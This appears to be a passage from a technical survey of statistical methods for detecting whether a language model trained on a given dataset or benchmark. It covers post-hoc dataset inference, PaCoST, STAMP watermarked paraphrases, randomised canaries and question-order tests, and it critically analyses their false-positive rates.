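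Machine-written text differs from human text, so the method needs a correction. The auditor trains two classifiers to tell real endings from synthetic ones. The first sees only the text, and the second also sees membership scores from the audited model. Each gives the probability $c$ that an ending is synthetic. For every pair, the auditor computes

$$\big[c_{\text{comb}}(\text{synthetic})-c_{\text{comb}}(\text{real})\big]-\big[c_{\text{text}}(\text{synthetic})-c_{\text{text}}(\text{real})\big]$$

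and uses a t-test to check whether the mean is above zero. The first bracket is how well the combined classifier separates the pair, and the second is how well the text alone does. Zhao and colleagues also force the weights on the membership scores to be positive. Synthetic text is usually easier to predict than human text, and with negative weights the classifier could turn that difference into apparent evidence of training.

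In the blog experiment, this method gave a p-value of 0.01 for the posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts it had not. In the full results for 16 subsets of the Pile, every training portion had a p-value below the paper's cut-off of 0.05, and no unused portion did. Four of the unused portions were close to the cut-off, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, although the text of the paper describes them all as above 0.1.

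The quality of the synthetic text strongly affects the test's result. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the documents instead, a text-only classifier separated the real and synthetic versions with an AUC of 0.99. The test then gave a p-value of 1.0 whether or not the model had trained on the documents. When they kept their own generator but left out the correction, the p-value was below 0.001, again whether or not the model had trained on the documents.

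Membership scores can help separate real from synthetic endings even when the model trained on neither. The combined classifier can therefore do better than the text-only one for reasons other than membership, contrary to what Zhao and colleagues argue. The text-only classifier is a small network trained on about 2,000 short texts, so it will miss some signs of machine writing that a large language model's token probabilities are good at revealing. DetectGPT, one of the 52 scores in LLM Dataset Inference, began as a detector of machine-written text.

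*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem for image models. Its method passes the suspect images through the autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds an image) that helped produce the synthetic images, so that both sets carry the same artefacts. It also uses a generator from a different family than the audited model, because a model tends to predict output from its own family unusually well. The second precaution seems sensible for text too.

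### The 2026 audit

Zarzecki and colleagues tested how well such methods work on benchmarks, which are far smaller than the collections the methods' inventors used. They applied LLM Dataset Inference, post-hoc dataset inference and a third method, CoDeC, to 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. CoDeC places another document from the same dataset before each document and records how often this lowers the model's confidence. CoDeC assumes that examples raise a model's confidence on unfamiliar material, but have little effect or lower it if the model has memorised the dataset. A CoDeC score above 0.8 counts as evidence of training on the dataset, and a score below 0.6 as evidence against it.

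For some models, including Pythia, OLMo 2 and several medical and Polish models, Zarzecki and colleagues could compare the results with what they knew about the training data. Of 335 such outcomes, 201 were correct, or 60%. Adding up the results by method gives:

| Method | Correct | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 | 144 | 73% |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 | 47 | 53% |
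| CoDeC | 71 | 144 | 49% |

CoDeC's total includes inconclusive scores, which the audit doesn't count as correct.

LLM Dataset Inference was right in 73% of the 144 cases. It wrongly reported training on the data in 14 cases and missed actual training in 25. This is only six percentage points better than always answering that the model had not trained on the data, which would have been right in 96 cases (67%).

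Benchmarks usually come in a training split, which anyone may use to train a model, and a test split reserved for evaluation. An auditor who suspects that a developer used the training split will naturally use the test split as the held-out set. In 24 of the 144 cases, the suspect set was a training split that the model had not trained on, and LLM Dataset Inference wrongly flagged 14 of these. It flagged none of the 72 unused test and validation splits.

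Six of the 14 came from OLMo 2, where the test flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP for all three model sizes, although the audit lists both as unused. It also flagged the training split of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which the developers did use. An auditor who saw only the verdicts could not have told the split that was used from the two that were not. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test splits of MMLU and DROP may differ in difficulty, style or construction, but they did not measure this.

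*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' own report, lists the GSM8K training split among the data used in a late stage of training. For benchmarks used in evaluation, including MMLU and DROP, the developers filtered FLAN, a collection of instruction data. They removed any document if 10% or more of its word sequences overlapped with a training, validation or test question. The report describes this filter only for FLAN, but benchmark questions can also reach a corpus through ordinary web pages, and the *Gaperon* estimate for MMLU suggests that many did. "Unused" therefore means that the developers did not deliberately include the split, and some of the MMLU result could reflect real exposure.

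The Polish PLLuM models provide a cleaner example. Their developers trained base models, then trained some of them further on alignment data, which is meant to bring a model's answers into line with people's preferences. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the alignment data in the chat models that had trained on it, but it also flagged that data in all five base models, which the developers made before the alignment training. The p-values rounded to 0.00 in both groups.

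Post-hoc dataset inference failed for a different reason. With 2,000 documents from each of four Pile subsets, about the size of a benchmark, the generator had too little text to learn from, and the text-only classifier separated real from synthetic endings with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. Only 12 of 32 outcomes were correct. The test detected none of the 16 real uses, and its only false positives were the four for Hacker News described earlier. Those four illustrate the weakness in the argument about the two classifiers. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, adding membership scores raised the AUC more on the part the model had not trained on (from 0.899 to 0.929) than on the part it had (from 0.899 to 0.912).

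Zarzecki and colleagues then repeated the test with the synthetic sets released by Zhao and colleagues, whose generator had been trained on nearly all of each subset. The text-only AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the test was correct in 23 of 32 cases. All nine errors were failures to detect data that had been used in training. The method may therefore be reasonable for a large archive, but few benchmarks contain enough text to train a generator this good.

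### Checking with a text-only classifier

The usual check is to train a classifier to tell the suspect documents from the held-out ones using only their text, as Das and colleagues did for WikiMIA's two sets. If it succeeds, the suspect and held-out sets differ in something other than whether the model under test was trained on them. Das and colleagues trained their classifier on 80% of the documents and tested it on the other 20%, because any classifier can find word combinations that separate the documents it was trained on.

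Auditors should run this check even when the two sets come from an official random split. *Leak It* (2026) applied a word-count classifier to the benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the training and test portions of the Pile. Dates in the text barely distinguished members from non-members (AUC 0.556), but word counts still reached an AUC of 0.646.

Careful selection can remove such differences. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) built matched sets of used and unused text for nine kinds of OLMo 2 training data. Both sets came from the same source, and a search algorithm chose used documents whose word frequencies, and dates where available, matched those of the unused ones. Where the OLMo 2 developers had filtered a source by quality, the documents came from just above and just below the cut-off. A word-count classifier then scored within 0.02 of chance on every kind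 of text.

They also tested seven of the nine kinds of text without the matching, drawing the used documents at random from the same source and matching only their number and total length. The AUCs of membership scores changed by as much as 0.42, and not in a consistent direction. On mathematical web pages, the AUC for perplexity rose by 0.29 and the AUC for the zlib ratio fell by 0.31. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a known difference between the sets makes a particular score conservative.

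A classifier that performs at chance is still weaker evidence than it seems, because its AUC is only an estimate. With $n$ test documents from each set, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about $\sqrt{1/(6n)}$. If an auditor has 1,000 documents in each set and tests the classifier on 20% of them, or 200 from each, the standard error is 0.029. Even a result of exactly 0.50 is compatible with a true AUC of almost 0.55. If the membership score responded to a difference of that size, the main test on all 1,000 documents would have an expected t of about 3.8. Cross-validation, which tests the classifier on every document once, lowers the standard error to about 0.013. But a true AUC of 0.52 would remain plausible, and that is enough for an expected t of 1.6 and a p-value below 0.1. The blog posts had a text-only AUC of 0.520, close to chance, and the main test still led to a false accusation.

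The result also depends on the classifier. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, a word-count classifier could not tell a generator's output from the original text (AUC 0.502), but a small neural network that also used word order reached 0.589 on the same texts. Passing a word-count test doesn't show that the texts match in grammar or style, so it makes sense to try at least one classifier of each kind.

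A text-only classifier cannot measure how familiar the documents are to the audited model for reasons other than training on the dataset. For example, two sets of exam questions may share a style and vocabulary, but if one is based on a textbook that many websites quote, that set may be easier for the model to predict even if it was trained on none of the questions. Filtering for clean held-out documents can create a similar difference. *OLMo-Detect* accepts a document as unused only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token sequences occur anywhere in the training data. This excludes near-copies, but it also favours unusual text, which is likely to be harder for the model to predict, and the used documents cannot pass through the same filter.

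If a classifier can tell the suspect documents from the held-out ones, the auditor needs other evidence to attribute a significant result to training. Training may still explain the result, because the sets may differ in ways that hardly affect the membership score.

### Checking with a control model

The other check is a placebo test like the one Banaei and colleagues ran, using a control model trained on neither set. For the alignment data, the PLLuM base models can serve as the control. Because the placebo test uses the same scores as the main test, it can detect differences that a text classifier might miss. The auditor should run it twice, once with the regression weights from the audited model and once with weights fitted to the control model, because a difference can appear under only one set of weights.

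A suitable control model is hard to find. It must have finished training before either set became public, or have training data that the auditor can search. For a benchmark that has been online for years, the only models old enough may be small and weak. A weak model may perform equally well on both sets, while a stronger one performs better on the suspect set because it has learned more about the subject. The control would then give a non-significant result even though the main test is biased.

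An earlier version of the audited model is usually a closer match, but the developer may have since added a lot of material on the same subject as the suspect set to the training data, without adding the set itself. The later model would then predict the suspect documents better than the earlier one, which is the same pattern that training on those documents produces.

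## Comparing each document with a rewritten copy

An auditor with no unpublished text can create a match for each document by rewriting it. A paraphrase of an exam question keeps the topic, the answer and most of the difficulty, and the model cannot have trained on a paraphrase that nobody has published. Scores for the two versions should be strongly correlated, which makes a paired test precise. If the model scores the originals higher on average, training on them is one possible reason.

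Training on the original is the only reason for a difference in scores if a model that had trained on neither version would score the two equally on average. The evidence suggests that such a model would often score a document and its machine-written paraphrase differently on average.

### PaCoST step by step

PaCoST (Paired Confidence Significance Testing), designed by Zhang and colleagues, is a test for question-and-answer benchmarks. It first prompts a language model (Llama-2-Chat with 7 billion parameters) to rephrase each question while keeping the meaning and all numbers unchanged.

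The audited model then answers both versions. The auditor shows the model each version with the answer it gave and asks whether that answer is correct. The score is the probability the model gives to "Yes". If the score is 0.92 for the original question and 0.85 for the paraphrase, the paired difference is 0.07.

The last step is a one-sided paired t-test on these differences. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of contamination. Otherwise the published algorithm returns "not contaminated", although a non-significant result cannot establish that.

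PaCoST measures confidence because a developer may train a model on a benchmark's answers without training it to predict the questions. The training may then have little effect on the loss on the question text. The answer may be a single letter, and the probability of that letter is also a poor score. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 gave its chosen letter a probability close to 1 whether the choice was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking the model about the correct answer instead of its own, but this failed to detect the training of Llama 2. They suggest that a model trained on the original questions does almost as well on the rephrased ones.

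### The fine-tuning experiment and the survey

To validate the test, Zhang and colleagues used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that came out after the models they tested. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, on the answers to 1,000 of the biology questions and kept 400 other questions aside. The p-values were:

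| Questions | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 used in fine-tuning | 0.12 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.46 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 400 not used | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The test was right in all eight cases. It still detected the training with only 100 of the 1,000 questions, with p-values of 0.02 for Llama 2 and 0.001 for Mistral.

Fine-tuning a model almost entirely on a benchmark leaves a much stronger trace than including the benchmark once in a large corpus. Rastogi and colleagues tested the second, harder case by scattering machine-rephrased versions of 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, once each, through 6.7 billion tokens of web text. They then continued training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the mixture. PaCoST detected contamination from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions (p = 0.0016), but not from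 the science questions in ARC-C (p = 0.33), MMLU (p = 0.19) or GSM8K (p = 0.21).

Zhang and colleagues then applied PaCoST to ten open models and six popular benchmarks, using 400 questions from each benchmark. Of the 60 p-values they list, 24 are below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce about three. Nine of the ten models have at least two significant results, and every benchmark has at least three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost all the models and benchmarks are suspected of contamination to some degree.

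Some of these results may well be correct, since benchmark questions are common in web text. But the paper does not name the models, so readers cannot compare the results with what developers have disclosed. With 400 pairs, a mean difference of only 0.08 standard deviations is enough for significance. A model could favor the original wording by that much for reasons unrelated to training on it.

### What pairing removes and what it leaves

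If the model trained on the originals, the expected paired difference is

$$E[d]=b+(\delta_{\text{original}}-\delta_{\text{paraphrase}})$$

where each $\delta$ is the amount by which this training raises the score of that version, and $b$ is the average difference between the versions under a model that trained on neither. Whatever the versions share, such as their topic, cancels within each pair. Pairing therefore removes differences between one document and another. It doesn't remove $b$, which is a systematic difference between the two versions, and PaCoST simply assumes that $b$ is zero.

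The term $\delta_{\text{paraphrase}}$ makes the test less sensitive, because some of what a model learns from a text also helps it predict a paraphrase. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase documents from Pythia's training data. The paraphrases' scores overlapped noticeably with those of both the originals and unseen documents, but their distribution differed from both. Some carry-over from training would produce this pattern, but the change of style could too.

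The more serious problem is $b$. Zhang and colleagues asked two people whether 200 sampled paraphrases kept the original meaning without merely repeating the text, and about 90% passed. This checks meaning, but a model can still be more confident on one of two questions that mean the same thing.

The paper's own p-values suggest that $b$ was negative, which would hide contamination. To test stability, Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure with five random seeds on Llama 2 before any fine-tuning. The p-values for the 400 questions were 0.99, 0.92, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, and those for the 1,000 questions ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. A one-sided p-value of 0.99 means that the model was more confident about the *paraphrases*, by a margin that would be significant in a test in the other direction, though the paper presents these results as consistent true negatives. The repeated runs probably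 share most of their questions, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

For another model, $b$ was positive. *MMBench-Live* (2026) describes an automatically updated benchmark of questions about images. Its creators generated 5,900 questions with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash and ran PaCoST on Qwen2.5-VL, a model older than either question writer. Qwen2.5-VL could not have trained on the new questions, but it was more confident about them than about their paraphrases, with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The results for the new questions and for the older benchmark they were modelled on were:

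| Benchmark | Mean difference in confidence | $d_z$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (older) | 0.0118 | 0.097 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| MMBench-Live (new) | 0.0060 | 0.059 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

About half of the difference on the older benchmark therefore also appears where the model could not have trained on the questions. The other half could come from contamination, or from the older questions having different authors and a different style. *MMBench-Live* uses the figures only to compare the two benchmarks, not to diagnose either one.

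A bias with a $d_z$ of 0.059 would make a test on 400 questions significant about 32% of the time, or 19 times in 60. The survey of ten models had 24 significant results in 60 tests, so a very small bias could account for most of them. The survey covered other models and benchmarks, so this calculation doesn't show that its findings were false.

### Can a classifier tell the versions apart?

Rastogi and colleagues applied the text-only check from the previous section to original texts and machine paraphrases. Their classifier used word counts alone, with five-fold cross-validation. They also tested whether it could distinguish two machine paraphrases of the same texts. The AUCs were:

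| Dataset | Original against paraphrase | Paraphrase against paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| MMLU | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| ARC-C | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.51 |

On four of the five datasets, the classifier separated originals from paraphrases with an AUC above 0.8, so the two versions clearly differ in vocabulary even though they have the same meaning. Rastogi and colleagues avoid comparing originals with paraphrases in their own test. The owner instead publishes one of several machine paraphrases, chosen at random, and keeps the others for comparison.

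An auditor cannot use the classifier to predict which version the audited model will favour. Rastogi and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to favour machine-written text. That would make $b$ negative, as it seems to have been for Llama 2, and PaCoST would then miss contamination. But the result for Qwen2.5-VL suggests a bias in the opposite direction, so an auditor cannot assume that the bias protects developers from false accusations.

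### PaCoST on data with a known history

In their 2026 paper on detecting non-membership, Shetty and colleagues ran PaCoST on two versions of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. One was the original model. The other had continued training on 6 billion tokens of other text with 500 to 650 documents mixed in from each of five sources. The original model had seen none of these documents. The p-values were:

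| Source | Model that had not trained on the documents | Model that had |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.045 |
| Hacker News | 0.683 | 0.999 |
| ArXiv | 0.158 | 0.122 |
| Common Crawl | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Reddit | 0.001 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

At the 0.05 level, PaCoST's verdict depended only on the source of the documents. It flagged PubMed, Common Crawl and Reddit for both models, and Hacker News and ArXiv for neither. The strongest evidence of contamination in the table is for PubMed in the model that was not trained on the documents, and the weakest is for Hacker News in the model that was.

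Shetty and colleagues attribute the false positives to the distribution shift that paraphrasing introduces, as Rastogi and colleagues had argued. A constant shift $b$ would explain them, but training should then have raised the t-statistic for every source. Instead, it fell from about 7 to 1.7 for PubMed, and it also fell for Hacker News and Common Crawl. Either the further training changed how the model responds to paraphrases in general, or the score measured very little. Subtracting the original model's result would not have fixed the test, because the t-statistic fell for three of the five sources.

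The rerun tested PaCoST on running text, which it was not meant for. Shetty and colleagues had to change the prompts to ask the model whether a passage was "correct" instead of whether its answer to a question was. That question makes little sense for a Reddit post, and a small model without instruction tuning may not answer it meaningfully. The results are therefore strong evidence against using PaCoST on ordinary documents, but weaker evidence about its reliability on benchmarks with instruction-tuned models.

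### Changing a single word

An auditor could reduce machine style by asking for lighter edits, but machine style is not the whole problem. Nik Khah tested one-word edits, which give about as close a match as an auditor could hope to make. The study took 92 sentences of 10 to 16 words that occur in OLMo 2's training data, all from the six novels mentioned earlier, and replaced one word in each with a near-synonym of the same register, such as "cottage" for "house" or "remarked" for "said". A search of the main training corpus confirmed that the edited sentences did not occur there.

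The original had the lower loss in 92% to 100% of the pairs, depending on model size, and the median gap was about 0.4 nats per token. For a 15-token sentence, that adds up to 6 nats, which makes the original about 400 times as probable as the edited version. If 85 of 92 originals had the lower loss, a test based only on that count would give a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Memorisation may not explain this gap, even though the evidence for it looks overwhelming and all 92 sentences were in the training data. If memorisation did explain it, the gap should be larger for sentences that the model had seen more often. In the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, the gap was the same, within the noise, for sentences with fewer than ten copies in the training data and for those with hundreds. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.33 nats for sentences with 1 to 9 copies to 0.57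 for those with 100 to 999, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Nik Khah concludes that the gap measures the author's word choice. Jane Austen wrote "quite a week", and the editor changed it to "rather a week". Austen had already used the word that suited the sentence best, so the editor had to pick from the words she had passed over. A model trained on a great deal of English will usually assign Austen's choice a higher probability, whether or not it was trained on the novel. The replacement can also make the following words harder to predict, because the context is now slightly odd.

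The study has no pairs in which the original was absent from the training data, so it cannot rule out a gap that appears with the first copy and does not grow with further copies. Such memorization would be unusual, since Wei and colleagues found that benchmark questions became steadily easier to detect between 1 and 64 copies. The effect would also have to be much larger than the one Banaei and colleagues measured from a single exposure, which was 0.022 nats per token in an OLMo 2 model the same size as the smallest one in this study. The gap from changing one word is about 18 times as large.

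Memory does seem to contribute when a sentence appears many more times in the training data. For a dozen famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, the gap was 0.55 nats in the smallest model, 0.79 in the middle one and 0.93 in the largest. The gap did not grow as much with model size for any group of ordinary sentences. However, few benchmark questions are likely to appear a thousand times in a training corpus.

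Pairing made the problem harder to see. When Nik Khah compared members with non-members without using the pairs, loss had an AUC of only 0.60, because sentences vary widely in difficulty. Comparing each sentence with its own edit removed that variation and left a small, consistent difference in favor of the author's word, so the original had the lower loss more than nine times out of ten. A full paraphrase changes many words at once, and a language model may choose smoother wording than the author did. This could be why $b$ is positive in some experiments and negative in others.

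### Estimating the bias from other text

In *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models*, Ren, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) accept that paraphrasing shifts the scores and try to measure the shift. Their method paraphrases only the second half of each text and scores that half by its loss, given the original first half. They found that paraphrasing a whole training text raised its loss only slightly, while paraphrasing only the second half raised it much more. Their explanation is that the original opening prompts the model to continue with the wording it has memorised.

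Because of the shift, Ren and colleagues argue that the usual significance levels do not apply. They run the same procedure on an auxiliary set of text that the model cannot have seen, such as recent news. They conclude that the model trained on the suspect set only if the suspect set's p-value is far smaller than the auxiliary set's and falls faster as the sample grows. On five public language models, the method flagged 97% of the samples from the training data and almost none of the others.

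These figures are less conclusive than they look. For each dataset, Ren and colleagues drew 100 samples of 500 texts, sometimes from a pool of just over 900, so the samples overlap heavily and nearly repeat one comparison. The training samples came from the Pile, while the samples not used in training were web pages collected in 2024 or material from a cartoon caption contest. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of training from differences between the sources.

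The method also assumes that paraphrasing shifts the suspect and auxiliary sets by about the same amount, although Ren and colleagues say the two sets need not come from the same distribution. The PaCoST rerun suggests that this assumption is risky. For the Pythia model that had seen neither source, the p-value was 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ for PubMed and 0.683 for Hacker News. PaCoST uses a different score, but if loss behaved the same way, an auditor who used Hacker News as the auxiliary set would find that PubMed easily met the p-value criterion and could wrongly accuse the developer of training on it. Unseen text of the same kind as the suspect documents would be a safer auxiliary set, but paraphrasing was supposed to remove the need for such held-out data.

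## Choosing the published version at random

A machine-written paraphrase can differ in style from the original, and an unpublished draft is usually less polished than the final text. Dataset owners who plan ahead can avoid both problems by preparing several equivalent versions of each document, publishing one at random and keeping the others private. A model that never saw the published version may still predict it better than the private ones by luck, but the owner can calculate how likely that is.

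### Why outsiders cannot measure the false-positive rate

Before accusing a developer, an auditor should know how often the test would flag the developer's model if it had not trained on the documents. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that outsiders cannot find this out. They imagine a developer who has collected a document $x$ and flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The false-positive rate is the probability that the test flags the model when the developer has removed $x$:

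$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[T(f,x)\in S\big]$$

$D_0$ is the training data without $x$, $f$ is a model trained on it, $T$ is the test statistic, and $S$ is the set of values that the auditor treats as evidence of training. The probability is over the random elements of training, such as the order of the data. The auditor would have to train many models on $D_0$ to estimate this probability. Outsiders don't know what $D_0$ contains or how the developer trained the model, and even one training run of that size would cost too much.

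Auditors usually keep the model fixed and estimate the test's false-positive rate by running it on other documents the model has not seen. Zhang, Das and colleagues use a hypothetical "bad model" to show that this estimate can be wrong. Suppose that models not trained on $x$ have a loss on it of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, depending on randomness in training. Their loss on every other unseen document is always 1. An auditor who reports training whenever the loss is below 0.5 will falsely accuse half of the models that have not trained on $x$. But the rule never produces a false positive on the other unseen documents, so the auditor estimates a false-positive rate of zero.

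A larger dataset doesn't solve this. If 500 suspect documents all behaved like $x$, independently of one another, their average loss would be close to 0.5, compared with 1 for the other documents, and the auditor would accuse the developer almost every time. The auditor could discover the mistake only by finding the same gap in a suitable control model.

Some researchers compare texts published just before the model's cutoff date with texts published just after it, so that the two sets are as similar as possible. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that the developer may have collected data from the texts' source months before the cutoff. In that case, none of the texts published just before the cutoff would be in the training data, even if the model had trained on older texts from the same source.

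They also object to using unpublished drafts as held-out documents, as Maini and colleagues had suggested, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter", and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from a model's training data. The model would still predict the published text better than the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because it had trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites about Harry Potter. For a fair comparison, someone would have to rewrite all of those pages to use "Leo Osborne" and retrain the model.

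### The rank bound

Zhang, Das and colleagues propose randomizing the choice of text, which the owner controls. The owner prepares $N$ alternatives, draws one uniformly at random and publishes it. Later, the auditor ranks all $N$ by the model's loss, lowest first, and reports that the model was trained on the published one if it is among the top $k$. If the model does not depend on the draw, the probability of a false positive is at most $k/N$.

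The proof is short. Take any model that does not depend on the draw. Its losses on the $N$ alternatives are fixed numbers, and at most $k$ alternatives can be in the top $k$. The owner had a $1/N$ chance of publishing each alternative, so the chance of having published one of the top $k$ is at most $k/N$. This is true of every such model, so it is also true on average over all the models that training might have produced:

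$$\Pr[\text{rank}\le k]=\mathbb{E}_f\Big[\Pr_x\big(\text{rank}(f,x)\le k\big)\Big]\le\frac{k}{N}$$

If several alternatives have the same loss, the auditor should break the tie at random or place the published one last.

The auditor doesn't need to know anything about the training data or method. The false-positive rate stays controlled even for the bad model. Suppose one of 100 alternatives behaves like $x$, the other 99 always have a loss of 1, and the auditor reports training only if the published one ranks first. The owner has a 1% chance of publishing the alternative that behaves like $x$, and if ties are broken at random, the overall false-positive rate is exactly 1%.

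Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article. There are a billion possible numbers, but the auditor can draw 999 others and rank the published number among the 1,000. If it ranks in the top ten, the p-value is at most 0.01, and if it ranks first, the p-value is 0.001.

A number that appeared only once in the training data will rarely rank that high, so the site can give each article its own number and combine the results. Suppose it has 200 articles and keeps one unused number for each. A model that has not trained on the articles will rank the published number above the unused one about half the time. If a model ranks the published number higher for 120 of the 200 articles, the one-sided p-value is about 0.003.

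Creating more versions of each document makes it easier to detect training on a small collection. *RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) creates several versions of each code file by renaming a variable, publishes one at random, and later adds up the ranks of the published versions. With ten versions per file, the expected rank of a published version is 5.5 if the model has not trained on it. For 20 files, the standard error of the average rank is 0.64, so an average of 4.2 would give a p-value of about 0.02. With a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the method detected over 90% of the small code collections that models had trained on, compared with about 54% for the best earlier method.

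An owner can also put the same random string in many documents. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, compare the model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings. To see how many copies are needed for detection in a large model, they studied BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and mostly public training data. That data contained many hashes, which are random-looking codes that software computes from files. Detection was reliable for hashes that occurred more than about 90 times. Longer hashes were easier to detect because averaging over more tokens reduces noise. One 128-character hash stood out by ten standard deviations after 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes gave strong results only above 100 occurrences.

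Researchers call a random string inserted for this purpose a canary. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest hiding it in a web page's code, where crawlers may collect it but few people will read or discuss it. However, a developer can filter out hidden strings, and visible ones would spoil a benchmark. Wei, Wang and Jia also tried a subtler mark that replaces letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets. When Rastogi and colleagues applied this mark to TriviaQA, the accuracy of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters fell from 68.9% to 44.3%. Their own method, which rephrases the questions, lowered it to 66.3%.

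### STAMP step by step

Rastogi and colleagues call this method STAMP. The owner has a language model (Llama 3 70B in their paper) rephrase each document several times. Each version carries a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. As the model writes, a secret key and the preceding words determine which tokens are "green", and these are made slightly more likely. The published version and the private ones all use different keys.

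To test a model, the auditor computes its perplexity on every version and takes the difference

$$d_i=\text{PPL}(\text{public}_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{PPL}(\text{private}_{ij})$$

for each document $i$, where $m$ is the number of private versions. Training on the public version should make the difference negative. After clipping outliers, the auditor runs a one-sided paired t-test.

All the versions come from the same process, so machine style doesn't separate the published text from its matches, whereas it did in PaCoST. Rastogi and colleagues add the watermark because it makes the wording slightly more surprising, and earlier research suggests that models memorise surprising text better.

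The method also relies on models remembering wording as well as content, which the Hubble experiments partly support. Wei and colleagues found that a model trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions could not answer the original questions, so what it had learned was closely tied to the wording.

### What STAMP detected

Rastogi and colleagues tested STAMP in the same experiment as PaCoST, in which the model saw each rephrased question once. The p-values were:

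| Test | TriviaQA | ARC-C | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP without pairing | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| STAMP without watermarks | 0.02 | 0.0051 | 0.02 | 0.0014 |
| Full STAMP | 0.00012 | 0.00028 | 0.00070 | 0.0000066 |

The full test detected all four benchmarks. LLM Dataset Inference detected only TriviaQA and MMLU, even when its held-out set consisted of unseen questions from the same benchmarks. Watermarking lowered the p-values by factors of about 18 to 210. The paper's figures show an improvement of at least a hundredfold only for TriviaQA and GSM8K, although the paper describes the improvement as that large on every benchmark.

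With 1,000 pairs, these p-values correspond to small effects ($d_z$ between 0.10 and 0.14). Without the pairing, perplexity could not separate public from private versions (AUCs of 0.48 to 0.50). A bias of 0.1 standard deviations, which is enough to invalidate a comparison with held-out documents, would be about as large as the effect, so STAMP can detect an effect this small only if the versions are equivalent.

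Longer texts gave a clearer result. The benchmark questions averaged 35 to 61 tokens. In a separate experiment with 500 research paper abstracts, which averaged about 210 tokens, the p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹² and the $d_z$ was about 0.3.

In six of the twelve checks on unseen data, Rastogi and colleagues ran the test on the original Pythia model, which had not trained on any of the rephrased texts. The p-values ranged from 0.21 to 0.55. In the other six, they tested the model that had trained on the published versions, but on different documents from the same sources, watermarked with the same public keys. A model that had merely learned to favour a key's pattern would have produced low p-values on these documents. The p-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.73.

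They also tested four newer models on the same six datasets, and the lowest of those 24 p-values was 0.12. Across all 36 results, no p-value was below 0.05. If the results were independent, this would make a false-positive rate above about 8% unlikely, but the same texts recur across models, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

When Rastogi and colleagues used 600 questions, the p-values averaged about 0.001 on all four benchmarks. STAMP still detected contamination when the model had trained on only 40% of a benchmark's questions. Adding other training text weakened the result, but only slightly between 4 and 6 billion tokens. Commercial models train on thousands of times more text, so these results don't show that a single copy would be detectable in them, although larger models also memorise more.

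Adding private versions helped up to about five, as simple statistics would predict. If the versions of a document differ in perplexity by independent random amounts with variance $\sigma^2$, then the variance of $d_i$ with $m$ private versions is $\sigma^2(1+1/m)$. Going from one private version to five cuts the standard deviation by 23%, and adding more can cut it by at most another 9%.

### The order of a benchmark's questions

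In some benchmarks, the order of the questions was already chosen at random. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, point out that if the creators shuffled the questions before publication, every order was equally likely. A model that has not trained on the file would then assign the published order a higher probability than another order only by chance. Every order contains the same questions, so the difficulty of the text does not affect the comparison.

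In the simplest version of the test, the auditor joins the questions in their published order into one text and compares its log-probability with those of shuffled copies. With $m$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, so a very small one would take an impractical amount of computation. The model may also assign the published order a lower probability for some unrelated reason, such as where similar questions happen to fall, and this could hide an increase due to training.

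Oren and colleagues divide the file into shards of neighbouring questions. For example, 1,000 questions make 50 shards of 20. For each shard, the auditor shuffles the questions about 50 times and subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. A one-sided t-test on the 50 differences tests whether the model assigns a higher log-probability to the published order on average. If the creators shuffled the whole file, the order within each shard is a separate random draw, so the test doesn't depend on a single draw.

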